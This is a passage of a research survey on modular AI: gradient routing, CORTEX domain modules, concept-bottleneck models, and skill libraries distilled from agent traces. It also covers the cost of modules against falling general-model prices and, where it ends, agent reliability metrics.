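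The resulting parts are specialised and, to a degree, removable, but they aren't readable, because each expert is a stack of ordinary transformer layers. They aren't small either. Each token passes through only one of the four copies of each layer, so the computation stays close to the original model's, but the memory has to hold all four. An expert also can't be expected to work alone on a task that needs another expert's subject, such as a mathematical word problem, which needs both language and logic.

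### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, can give parts of a network a subject without separate experts. Training normally changes every weight a little in response to every example. In gradient routing, a developer decides which weights each kind of example may change. The update is

new weights = old weights − η · (mask × gradient)

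where η is the size of the step and the mask depends on the example. Suppose that a network has two weights and a passage about virology gives a gradient of (0.4, 0.3). With a mask of (0, 1), only the second weight changes. The network still uses both weights to process the passage, but what it learns from the passage goes into the second one. After training, the developer can delete that weight.

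One of the experiments used a small language model trained on children's stories. The researchers added neurons, routed the updates from stories about forests into them, and deleted them at the end. The model became much worse at forest stories and somewhat worse at other stories, and brief retraining did not easily restore the skill. The method also worked when only some of the forest stories were labelled. A plausible explanation is that once the added neurons represent forests, the network relies on them for unlabelled forest stories too, so further learning about forests ends up there.

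Gradient routing is the design most directly aimed at making parts of a model removable. It doesn't make the chosen weights interpretable, and a removed part may not work on its own. The developer also has to decide before training what might later need to be removed.

### Letting training assign the weights

In *CORTEX*, Meng, Tang and Wong (2026) use training to determine which weights belong to which domain. They divide each weight matrix into groups, such as the channels of one attention head or a block of 128 MLP neurons. Each group has a share in each of seven modules, one for each of six domains and one that all the domains use. A group's shares add up to one and start equal.

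The assignment depends on how the domains want to change a group. If two domains push its weights in similar directions, the group should be shared. If one domain pushes much harder than the others, or in a different direction, the group should specialise. With two domains, the scores are

shared score = similarity of the two gradients

domain score = (length of the domain's gradient) / (sum of both lengths) − similarity

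where similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For a group with only two weights, the scores work out as follows.

| Gradient from code | Gradient from law | Shared score | Code score | Law score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (3, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| (3, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 | 1.75 | 1.25 |

Training gradually moves each group's shares towards the module with the highest score. The shares then control how strongly each example updates the group, much as the masks do in gradient routing. If a group belongs 90% to code and 10% to the shared module, code examples update it at full strength and legal examples at a tenth of that. By the end of training, a typical group's largest share is between 84% and 90%.

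Meng and colleagues applied this to a small model with 160 million parameters and to two pretrained models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. In the Qwen models, the domains were general text, code, mathematics, biomedicine, law and reasoning. To remove a module, they subtracted its share from every group, so removing the code module left a group that belonged 90% to code with a tenth of its strength. In Qwen3-8B, removing a module raised the loss by an average of 0.156 in its own domain and 0.011 in the others. The effect was much less selective when they shuffled the assignments and removed the same quantity of weights, so the modules do correspond to domains.

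These losses look less favourable when compared with those of an ordinary model. The middle columns of this table average the results for the six domains, and the last column adds the average rise after removal.

| Model | Loss after ordinary training on the same data | Loss with CORTEX | Loss in a domain without its module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.87 | 1.73 | 1.89 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.61 | 1.48 | 1.64 |

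Without its law module, the model would on average still predict legal text about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same data. Removing the module takes away roughly what CORTEX had gained over ordinary training, and most of the domain knowledge stays in other modules. Both Qwen models had also learned about all six domains before the experiment, and 5,000 updates may be too few to move that knowledge. A developer who needs to be sure that a model can't help with something dangerous could not rely on removing a module.

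The experiment suggests that specialisation need not reduce performance. CORTEX had a lower loss than ordinary training in every domain on both Qwen models. It also beat the best competing method on nine of twelve standard tests (six for each model). The shared module seems to matter, because training the small model without one lowered accuracy from 97.6% to 95.6% and made the other modules less selective. This fits the evidence from pruning that specialists depend on a common core.

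Meng and colleagues did not run any module on its own, so nobody knows whether one would be enough for its domain, even together with the shared module. Each training step takes 18–24% longer than usual and needs about 1.5 to 2.3 times as much memory on each processor. The method also requires a domain label for every training example. The finished model runs like any other dense model and costs the same to run, and its weights are no easier to interpret.

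### Predictions that pass through named concepts

Another design makes readability a condition at the model's output. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. It is a diffusion language model, which means that it generates text by filling in masked tokens, in this case in blocks of 64. What matters here is a concept module between the last layer and the step that scores the possible tokens. (This is the company's term. The concept module is a single stage that every prediction passes through, so it doesn't fit this report's definition of a module.)

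The concept module rewrites the final vector h as a sum of three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

Each concept has its own direction, and the model computes how strongly each one is present. Guide Labs built a library of more than 33,000 known concepts, each with a name, by having other models tag millions of documents, then labelled over a trillion tokens of training text. The model also has about three times as many unknown concepts, which have no labels and represent whatever the known ones miss. Separate loss terms train the model to detect the known concepts and to keep the unknown ones from duplicating them.

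The final step is linear, so a token's score is the exact sum of the parts' contributions. Suppose the token "verdict" gets 2.0 from the concept of court proceedings, 1.1 from unknown concepts and 0.4 from the remainder. Its score is 3.5, and concepts account for 3.1 of that, or 89%. In Steerling-8B, concepts account for about 88% on average. This figure includes the unknown concepts, so it overstates how much of a prediction a person can read. The breakdown also covers only the last step. It shows how much the concept of court proceedings added to the score, but the transformer layers that activated the concept are as hard to read as any others.

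The company claims that making a model readable reduces its performance only slightly. To check this, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of training compute, and describe the reduction as "a small, fixed scaling offset". Their fitted curves don't fully support the word "fixed". In ordinary next-token models, ten times more compute lowers the loss by about 13% without the concept module and 15% with it, so the concept models would steadily catch up. The researchers attribute this difference mainly to the smallest models, which are handicapped by the size of the concept library. The library takes up about 89% of the total in a model with 10 million parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. The curves therefore give only a rough idea of how much performance a large model would lose.

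At full size, Steerling-8B reached a loss of 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 the researchers had predicted from small models of the same design. When they tested its abilities, its average score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. But those models also differ in their data and most of their design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the concept module.

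The remainder gives a more direct sign of how much ability a model loses by being made readable. Without it, every prediction would have to pass entirely through concepts. Madsen and colleagues tried this in a model with about a billion parameters, and it lost so much ability that they kept the remainder and left part of each prediction unexplained. Barnes had suggested this as one of the possible compromises for rebuilt models.

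Users can also steer the text towards a named concept by adding that concept's direction to the model's activations. In tests on 72 concepts after the main training run, steering made the subject more prominent than asking for it in the prompt did, but the writing got worse. On a combined measure of subject and quality with a maximum of 2, steering scored 1.02 and prompting 1.16. About a third of the concepts did not respond to steering at any strength, because the model had not been trained with it. Further training that included steering raised its score to 1.15, about level with the earlier score for prompting.

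Suppressing a concept works in a similar way, by pushing the activations away from its direction and lowering the scores of the words associated with it. This changes what the model writes but not the weights that hold the knowledge. Steerling-8B's final step is easier to interpret than an ordinary model's, but its skills are not separate parts that you could delete or run alone.

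## Turning a model's repeated behaviour into procedures

Developers can also try to get modules without inspecting the inside of a network or retraining it. They watch a general model do the same kind of task many times, identify the procedure it repeats, and store that procedure as text or code. This doesn't require access to the weights, so it works even with models that a company offers only through its own servers.

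The stored procedure can take three forms. Written guidance is text that a model reads before it starts a task. A callable procedure is a program that carries out several steps in one call. People can read and test it separately, but a model still decides when to call it and with what inputs. Free-standing code does the whole task with no model running, so it is the only form that is a module on its own.

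### Voyager's badly divided library

Much of this work goes back to Voyager, the Minecraft system that Conjecture's roadmap takes as a model. Leahy and Alfour complain about programs in its library with names like "catchFiveFishSafely" and "mineCopperOreWithStonePickaxe". The names suggest that choices such as the ore, the quantity and the tool are fixed inside each program, so mining iron or catching six fish would need new code. A programmer would more likely write one mining routine that takes these choices as inputs.

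A likely cause, according to *SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026), is that Voyager stores one function for each task it completes and doesn't merge near-duplicates.

### From traces to procedures

SKILL-DISCO looks for what many tasks have in common before it writes any code. It uses only traces of tasks the model completed. A trace is a step-by-step record of the model's actions and what it observed after each one. The method is meant for tasks with a finite number of states and actions, where the same action in the same state always has the same result.

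In one of the paper's examples, a model searches two drawers, a desk and a bed, then takes a book. In another trace, it searches two shelves and two drawers, then takes a mug. The places, objects and order of steps differ, but the procedure is the same. The model goes to the next place, opens it if possible and looks for the object, repeating these steps until it finds the object and takes it.

To find such procedures, a language model first rewrites each trace as a program, with variables for particular objects and loops for repeated actions. It then splits the programs into sub-goals, such as finding an object, and discards any that take only one action. Next, it groups sub-goals from different traces that have the same structure. Each group gets a score, which is roughly

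reusability = (traces that contain the procedure) / (all traces)

A procedure that occurs in 75 of 100 traces scores 0.75, and a quirk of a single trace scores 0.01. For each high-scoring group, the language model writes a specification that lists the inputs and what must be true before and after the procedure runs, then writes the procedure in Python. The system tests the code on tasks it has set aside, returns failing code to the language model with feedback, and drops procedures that keep failing.

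One of the published procedures searches a list of places for an item. It visits each place, opens it if it's closed, and stops when the item's name appears in the game's reply. The code accepts the name anywhere in the reply, even inside another word, so a search for "pen" would stop at the first reply that contains "open". The procedure would then return success, and a test that only checked for crashes would miss the mistake. The model that called the procedure might still detect the mistake, because it also receives the game's reply.

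### Results on household and web tasks

Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to build one library for ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and another for WebArena, a set of realistic tasks on working copies of websites. They gave the libraries, unchanged, to six models and tested the models on 134 new ALFWorld tasks and 406 new WebArena tasks.

| Model | ALFWorld, no library | ALFWorld, with library | WebArena, no library | WebArena, with library |
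|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.2 | 91.0 | 10.1 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.5 | 98.5 | 21.2 | 23.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.6 | 94.8 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 99.3 | 23.9 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.8 | 98.5 | 32.5 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5-chat | 91.0 | 98.5 | 32.5 | 37.0 |

(The figures are percentages of tasks completed.)

The library raised the small Qwen3.5-9B's score on ALFWorld from 54.5% to 98.5%. With it, Qwen did better than GPT-4o did without it (96.3%), but the difference is only three tasks, and GPT-4o reached 99.3% with the same library. Qwen's own improvement is much stronger evidence that the procedures are useful to another model.

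The number of turns (times the model had to select its next action) fell by 7.7% to 68.2%. Qwen3.5-9B had the largest drop, from 10.8 turns per ALFWorld task to 3.4, and its cost per task fell by 41%. But fewer turns don't always save money, because the model also has to process descriptions of the procedures. When GPT-4o worked on WebArena with an agent design that acts by writing code, the library cut turns by 22% but raised the cost per task by 12%.

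Merging similar procedures was essential. When the researchers made procedures from each trace separately, GPT-4o got 43 overlapping procedures instead of five, and its ALFWorld score fell to 53.0%, far below its score with no library. Storing the merged procedures as text instead of code lowered the score only to 97.0%, but more than doubled the amount of text the model had to read.

The method helped less on web tasks, where even the best model with a library failed 63% of the time. With GPT-4o, 21.5% of procedure calls on WebArena ended in an error, compared with none on ALFWorld. Guo and colleagues also expect no benefit for tasks such as reading comprehension or writing text, which depend more on understanding language than on a repeatable sequence of actions.

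### Guidance that contains one model's workarounds

*WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) stores what a model learns as written guidance. One agent attempts training tasks, a second records recurring mistakes and successful strategies in a wiki, and a third reads the wiki and proposes a change to the guidance. The system keeps the change only if it improves the score on separate validation tasks. The finished guidance goes into the prompt in full. It raised five models' average scores across five benchmarks by 12 to 24 percentage points.

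The researchers then gave some models guidance that other models had developed. On spreadsheet tasks, the results for Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash depended heavily on which model had developed the guidance.

| Source of the guidance | Gemini-3.5-Flash's score on spreadsheets |
|---|---|
| No guidance | 50.5% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 76.6% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 63.4% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 18.1% |

The guidance from Qwen-3.5-4B included workarounds for that model's weaknesses, such as keeping Python commands to a single line. These workarounds helped Qwen, which improved from 14.6% to 21.1%, but kept Gemini from writing complete scripts. The guidance also called for extra checks, which sometimes used up Gemini's allowed steps before it had finished.

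A small model's guidance can also help a larger one. Guidance on mathematics from the same Qwen-3.5-4B raised Gemini's score from 33.0% to 67.5%. On questions about long documents, Qwen-3.5-4B's guidance lowered its own score from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised Qwen-3.6-27B's from 42.1% to 52.9%. Tang and colleagues conclude that discovering a procedure and carrying it out are separate abilities. Developers therefore have to retest written guidance whenever they change the model that uses it.

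Written guidance can also become too specific, as Voyager's code did. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote screenplays from outlines, compared them with the professional originals, and recorded the lessons. One entry grew to 2,500 lines and read more like a log of incidents in particular stories than a set of rules. The researchers then limited each entry to 1,200 tokens, which forced the model to write more general advice.

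### Code that runs without a model

*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a Microsoft system for handling cloud network incidents that turns traces of an agent's work into code that runs without a model. An agent first investigates each new kind of incident freely. After at least ten successful runs, of which at least 90% followed the same sequence of actions, the system can fix the steps and call a model only to interpret or classify information. After at least 50 successful runs of this version, code can replace the remaining model calls if the model's classifications were at least 99% consistent, the code covers every variation in the inputs so far and passes the tests, and a person has reviewed it.

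After eight months, about 45% of runs used no model, 30% used one for particular steps, and 25% used the full agent. The cost per incident had fallen by more than 70%. The company was reporting on its own system and had no control group, but the saving is plausible. A full agent run uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, while a run with fixed steps that uses a model for only some of them takes 1,000 to 5,000. Using the midpoint of each range, we get an average of 0.25 × 30,000 + 0.30 × 3,000 = 8,400 tokens per run, 72% less than if the agent handled everything.

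A rare kind of incident may not appear in fifty successful runs. If the code would mishandle 2% of incidents, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them (0.98⁵⁰). Conditions can also change after the code goes into use. One program at Microsoft failed when a firmware update changed the format of a command's output. The system detected the failure and went back to using a model for that step until the workflow had completed another series of successful runs.

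Removing only some of the model calls carries a similar risk. *AgentPRO* (Ren and Wang, 2026) combined or simplified steps in 115 tasks that an agent had already completed once. Token use fell by 42%, but the new version completed only 110 tasks, even though it could fall back on the original way of working. Some of the five failures may be due to chance, since the original agent might not have completed all 115 a second time either.

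Other researchers have a model write free-standing code without first collecting traces of how a model does the task. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, had Gemini-2.5-Flash write Python programs that play text games. The system ran each program, showed Gemini what went wrong, and asked for a better version, up to 256 times per game. A program scored 0 if it made an illegal move and otherwise

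score = 0.5 + 0.5 × reward

where the reward is the game's own result, from 0 to 1. On 16 one-player games, the finished programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 on its high reasoning setting. Running them cost almost nothing, while the tests of GPT-5.2 on two settings cost about $640. But GPT-5.2 did better in five of the games and the programs in only three, with eight ties. Lou and colleagues left out two-player games because writing a complete strategy for those is much harder.

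How well code can replace a model depends heavily on the input. In *Compiled AI* (2026), Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write programs from written specifications. The programs completed 96% of 400 tasks that required calling the right software function with the right values, and checks caught the other 16 programs before anyone used them. Writing a program took 9,600 tokens, while asking the model directly took 552 each time, so a program saves tokens after about 17 uses (9,600 / 552).

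The same approach failed on a set of 5,680 invoices with varied layouts and poorly scanned text. Code that searched for fixed text patterns got 20.3% of the key fields right, compared with 80.0% for the model. The pattern-matching code did especially badly on customer names and monetary amounts. Code that controlled the steps but called the model to read each field also scored 80.0%. This made the process more predictable, but the general model still did the difficult part, which was reading the fields.

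*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tasks by whether a program can fix the steps in advance. Adding the highest-rated headphones under $200 to a basket needs no model once someone has written the program. Summarising product reviews follows fixed steps but needs a model to understand the text. Carrying out whatever a manager asks for in an email can't follow a fixed program, because nobody knows the steps until the email arrives. An earlier analysis cited in the paper grouped 81% of WebArena tasks with the headphones task and 19% with the review task, assuming that every website offers a complete set of functions for programs to call.

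Chow and colleagues had to build those functions by hand for each site. Their system also writes a new program for every request, so it doesn't build up a library. It completed 77.8% of tasks, compared with 66.7% for an agent that had similar access but chose one step at a time. However, the system averaged 327 seconds per task, while the agent averaged 87. Free-standing code saves time mainly when developers reuse it.

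### Copying behaviour and recovering mechanism

A procedure made from traces describes what a model did on the tasks that developers recorded, not how it would handle a different one. Suppose a general model decides on refunds, and developers record 1,000 decisions, all about purchases under £100. If two rules fit every decision, the records don't show which one the model would follow for a more expensive purchase.

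| Request | Rule A: refund within 30 days | Rule B: refund within 30 days if under £500 | The model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| £40, after 10 days | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| £60, after 45 days | No refund | No refund | No refund |
| £2,000, after 12 days | Refund | No refund | Not recorded |

A system that prefers short programs would probably choose Rule A. If the model follows Rule B, the new code will pay out £2,000 where the model would have refused. A thousand more records of small purchases wouldn't reveal the difference.

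Analysing a network's internals can reveal such differences. Gao and colleagues used a bracket-counting circuit in their sparse model to predict that the model would make mistakes on long lists, then confirmed the prediction. Traces from short lists would have suggested a procedure that always closes brackets correctly, which would be better code than the model's own method but a wrong account of how the model works. SKILL-DISCO discards failed traces, which helps it produce working procedures but removes evidence of when the model fails.

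Developers who only want a working refund module may not care how the original model decides. They can write down the rule they want and test the code against it. If they need to match the model, they can test it on a £2,000 purchase, but only if they think of that case. Reading the model's mechanism might reveal the £500 limit without anyone having thought to look for it, though nobody can yet read a frontier model that well.

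## What a module costs compared with a general model

A developer can lose money on a module even if it does a task for a tenth of a general model's price. The developer must first pay to find, build and check the module, then recover that cost a cent or two per task while general models get cheaper.

### The full account

Finding a module means taking a model apart and labelling the pieces, or collecting traces of its behaviour. Building it means turning the right pieces into something that runs alone, and checking it means testing both the labels and the finished module. Somebody then has to maintain the module. For example, a firmware update broke one of Microsoft's incident programs. Each task also adds the cost of running the module, routing the task to it, and using the general model for whatever the module can't handle.

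Researchers have reported prices for only a few of these items, mostly the cheap ones. For example, the library of programs for attention heads cost about $150 in API fees, and an agent can analyse a component for less than a dollar. Taking the model apart may cost far more. Bushnaq and colleagues used at least twice as much computation to decompose their small language model as it took to train it, and training a sparse model can take 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount. Nobody knows what it would cost to extract a whole skill from a frontier model.

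Whatever the fixed cost is, the developer recovers it after

number of tasks = F / (g − m − r − e · g)

where F is the fixed cost of finding, building and checking the module. For each task, g is the general model's price, m is the cost of running the module and r is the cost of routing. The fraction of tasks that escalate is e. The bottom of the formula is the saving per task. The formula assumes that every task goes through the router and the module first, so an escalated task costs the general model's full price on top.

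The figures in this table are invented. They assume a fixed cost of $200,000 and an escalation rate of 10%.

| | Starting prices | Only the general model gets five times cheaper | All running costs fall fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | $0.02 | $0.004 | $0.004 |
| Module | $0.002 | $0.002 | $0.0004 |
| Router | $0.001 | $0.001 | $0.0002 |
| Escalation | $0.002 | $0.0004 | $0.0004 |
| Saving per task | $0.015 | $0.0006 | $0.003 |
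| Tasks to break even | 13.3 million | 333 million | 67 million |

If only the general model gets cheaper, a fivefold price cut shrinks the saving 25-fold, because the module and the router still cost the same. A sixfold cut would eliminate the saving, so no number of tasks would recover the $200,000.

At the starting prices, the module saves money as long as fewer than 85% of tasks escalate. After the fivefold price cut, it saves money only if fewer than 25% do.

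Maintenance adds to the number of tasks the module has to do. If upkeep costs $60,000 a year, the first 4 million tasks each year pay only for upkeep, or the first 100 million after the price cut. The fixed cost per module depends on how many modules come out of one decomposition. If taking a model apart cost $10 million, the share of each module would be $100,000 with a hundred modules and $2 million with five. (None of these figures include the cost of wrong answers, which may matter more than the running costs.)

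### Small specialists in agent systems

Developers can also get a cheap module for one job without reverse-engineering a general model. Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* that small models should handle most tasks in agent systems. They call a model small if it runs fast enough on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. An agent typically needs a model for a few kinds of request, such as working out what a user wants or filling in a tool's inputs, and needs the answers in one fixed format. Its prompts already restrict the general model to a small part of what it can do, so a small model fine-tuned for those prompts should be enough.

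According to Belcak and colleagues, serving a model with 7 billion parameters involves 10 to 30 times less delay, energy and computation than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. The invented module above is at the lower end of that range of savings. Fine-tuning takes a few hours of GPU time and 10,000 to 100,000 examples, which the agent produces as it works.

To replace the general model, developers record the agent's calls to it, leaving out conversations with users. They remove private data, sort the records into clusters of similar requests, and fine-tune a small specialist model on each cluster. They can also distil the general model into the small ones. As the work changes, they repeat the process with new records.

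An extracted module therefore has to compete with a specialist as well as with the general model. Suppose a specialist costs $5,000 to make and has the same running costs as the module. It would break even after 333,000 tasks, compared with 13.3 million for the module. The extra $195,000 for the module would be worth spending only if the module were easier to inspect or failed less often.

Belcak and colleagues also consider the objection that a large model will always do better than a small one of the same generation, however narrow the task, because it understands language and the world better. They reply that the studies behind this claim don't take fine-tuning into account, and that a small model is cheap enough to run that it can reason for longer. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), which compares models by the expected cost of a correct answer, gives some reason to doubt the second point. It found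 that common techniques for using more computation per question rarely made correct answers much cheaper, although it did not focus on fine-tuned specialists.

Another objection is that a specialised module's server sits idle when nobody needs the module's one skill, whereas a company that serves one general model to thousands of customers can keep its processors busy. Suppose a server costs $4 an hour and can run the module 2,000 times in that hour, which gives the $0.002 per task in the example. If only 200 tasks arrive in an hour, each one costs $0.02, as much as with the general model. The developer also has to pay people to look after the servers. Belcak and colleagues accept that the objection is valid and say the answer depends on the case, but they expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to help small models.

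Few companies have published measurements that could settle whether specialised modules cost less than general models. For instance, much of Microsoft's saving on network incidents came from ordinary code, so it is little evidence that small models save money. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, also recommends small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases, but its evidence comes from technical reports and public benchmarks.

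In July 2026, OpenAI was moving the automatic review feature in its ChatGPT app and coding tool from GPT-5.4 to the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, according to the newsletter Latent Space (2026). Review looks like the kind of narrow, repetitive job that Belcak and colleagues have in mind, but OpenAI chose to save money by giving it to another general model.

### Cheap general models

A module has to compete with cheap general models such as OpenAI's Luna. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), Luna scored 51 on a combined index of benchmarks, compared with 59 for OpenAI's larger GPT-5.6 Sol, and cost about 80% less per task. Three weeks later, OpenAI cut Luna's price by another 80%. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI partly credited Sol, which had found calculations that the models could do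 in advance, skip or run in parallel.

If Luna still uses as many tokens as before, it now costs about 4% as much per task as Sol. In the invented example, a model costing 4% of the general model's $0.02 would cost $0.0008 per task, while the module and router together cost $0.003. A developer whose tasks are easy enough for the cheap model would therefore pay more by using the module.

### How fast prices fall

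Costs have also fallen steeply over the longer term. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score in science, mathematics and programming fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, among the models that offered the best performance for their price. They calculated cost by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for them.

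On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. A module for routine work may therefore keep its price advantage much longer than one for difficult work.

A module would share only part of these savings. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a roughly threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts their figure for hardware at about 1.3-fold. Much of the rest seems to come from competition between providers. A module benefits from cheaper hardware and, if it is still a neural network, may also benefit from faster software for running networks. It does not benefit from better ways of training new models, because it is already finished. If the general model's price fell fivefold in a year and the module's and router's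 costs fell only 1.3-fold, break-even in the example would rise to about 155 million tasks.

Over the same period, the cost of running the newest and most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because they were bigger and reasoned for longer. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of abstract puzzles. Developers should compare a module with the cheapest general model that can do the job, because almost any module would look cheap next to o3 at that price.

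### Price per token and price per task

Providers charge by the token, but a developer needs to know the price of a completed task, which can rise even when the price per token falls. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens for a task, so the task costs $0.02. Its successor costs $5 per million but uses 6,000 tokens to reason through the same task, which now costs $0.03.

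Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tried to measure both prices by combining 21,024 list prices with a capability scale based on benchmark scores. For models of equal capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an error range of 10% to 59%. Prices fell in steps when new models appeared, and did not fall between January and July 2026.

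Zhu could not tell whether the price of a completed task had risen or fallen, and withdrew a finding about it that had appeared in an earlier version of the paper. The token counts came from a single set of measurements in the summer of 2026. Zhu had to use the same counts for all the earlier months, so they could not show whether a model's token use had changed.

Zhu also found that the prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year, so a developer who keeps using the same general model gets little of the overall fall in prices. To get the rest, the developer has to switch to newer models and retest prompts and written guidance each time. A fair comparison with a module should include the cost of switching and retesting in the general model's total.

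Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the cost per task, taking into account the number of tokens used. They found that the cost of a fixed level of performance had fallen about 13-fold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Like Gundlach and colleagues, they followed the cheapest ways of reaching a given score, whereas Zhu's index covers the whole market. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports their caution that real users save less because they don't constantly switch to the cheapest model. The cost fell by an average of 66% a quarter just after a model first reached a score, and by 32% a quarter two years later.

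### How long the saving lasts

How long the hypothetical module would last varies widely across these estimates. The table assumes that the general model's price per task falls at a steady rate and that the module and the router cost the same as before. Zhu's rate is for the price per token, so it applies only if the number of tokens per task stays the same.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Time until the module saves nothing | Tasks per month needed to recover $200,000 |
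|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, whole market | 1.7-fold | 3.5 years | 0.9 million |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lowest science scores | 1.7-fold | 3.4 years | 0.9 million |
| Gundlach and colleagues, slower overall rate | 5-fold | 13 months | 2.8 million |
| Gundlach and colleagues, faster overall rate | 10-fold | 9 months | 4.0 million |
| Emberson and Roodman | 13-fold | 8 months | 4.4 million |
| Gundlach and colleagues, highest science scores | 31-fold | 6 months | 5.9 million |

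In every row, the module has to complete about 37 million tasks before its advantage disappears. That is nearly three times the 13.3 million it would need at constant prices, because the saving per task shrinks from 1.5 cents to nothing and averages only about half a cent. If prices fall faster, the module has less time to complete those tasks.

Routine tasks probably belong near the top of the table, since general models have been able to do many of them for years. But even the slower rate that Emberson and Roodman found after two years, 32% a quarter, is a 4.7-fold fall each year. A single price cut can lower the price as much as a year of the trend, as Luna's did.

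### Sutton's argument and a reply

Cheaper computation is also the basis of a broader argument against modules. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are by far the most effective in the end. Researchers tend to work as if the amount of computation were fixed, so they build in what people know about a problem. This helps until computation gets cheaper and general methods overtake the hand-built ones. In Sutton's chess example, the methods that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to use people's understanding of the game. This example counts against Conjecture's idea of a program that is good at chess for the same reasons people are.

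Extracted modules are different because a general method learned their contents first. For instance, a network learned binary addition from examples before MIPS turned the network's procedure into Python. In this sense, extraction builds on general methods and doesn't have to compete with them.

This only partly answers Sutton's argument. A finished module doesn't improve when computation gets cheaper, while developers can use more computation to train the next general model. People's assumptions can also return during extraction, when someone decides where one module ends and another begins, or leaves out a part that has no simple description. The argument therefore seems strongest for skills that are still improving, such as mathematical research. It matters much less for binary addition, where a correct program can't become more accurate.

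### When a module becomes outdated

General models that reach the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have stayed there for a median of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. If extracting a module takes six months, the top model will probably change three or four times before the module is ready.

But the module doesn't get worse when another model outscores its parent. Since September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. That is about two points in seven weeks, which is less than the uncertainty in some scores. For example, the 90% interval for OpenAI's o1 runs from 140.9 to 143.7. A new leader may therefore be no better at the one task the module does.

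A high score on the index doesn't guarantee good work either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a test from November 2026 in which six models attempted tasks from Epoch's own work. None, not even the two models at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

A module becomes outdated sooner when there is more room to improve on its performance. If a module sorts emails into folders with 99% accuracy, a new general model can improve on it by at most one percentage point, so the module is likely to become obsolete only if something cheaper can replace it. A module that looks for security flaws in code could fall behind within months, because each new general model may find flaws the module misses, and attackers can use the new model too.

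How long a module stays useful also depends on why people wanted it. Barnes wanted to rebuild a model so that people could trust it, but such a copy is of little use as an explanation once developers replace the original with a model that may work differently. A refund program that follows the company's written rules stays useful until the rules change, whichever model it came from.

### Tasks that favour modules

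Modules are most likely to save money on tasks that come up millions of times a year in much the same form, seldom change and have a clear test of success. The saving per task is larger when a general model needs thousands of tokens of reasoning to produce a short answer. Some developers have reasons besides price for using a module, for example if the system has to work offline or the data can't leave the building.

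A module with a low fixed cost can save money even if it handles fewer tasks. The programs in *Compiled AI*, for example, saved as many tokens in about 17 uses as it had taken to create them. But a module for material as varied as the scanned invoices in that study would probably have to escalate often, which would use up the saving.

Tasks at the limit of what the best models can do are a poor choice for extraction, because their prices fall fastest and newer models are most likely to do them better. Rare tasks are also a poor choice, even if they are easy. At the starting prices in the example, a company with 100,000 requests a year would save $1,500 annually and take 133 years to recover the $200,000 it spent.

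## Whether an assembly of modules is more reliable

If a module saves 1.5 cents per task but wrongly pays out $100 once in every thousand tasks, its mistakes cost an average of 10 cents per task, more than six times the saving. Reliability can therefore matter more than price, but people use "reliability" to mean several different things.

### Four kinds of reliability

Average accuracy is the share of tasks a system gets right. Consistency means that the system gets the same result when it repeats a task. A system has known limits if its users can tell which tasks it will probably get wrong. It stays within its assigned task if it takes no unrequested actions, such as changing a customer's address while handling a refund.

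Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering to measure reliability separately from average accuracy. For consistency, they run every task five times and compute

consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

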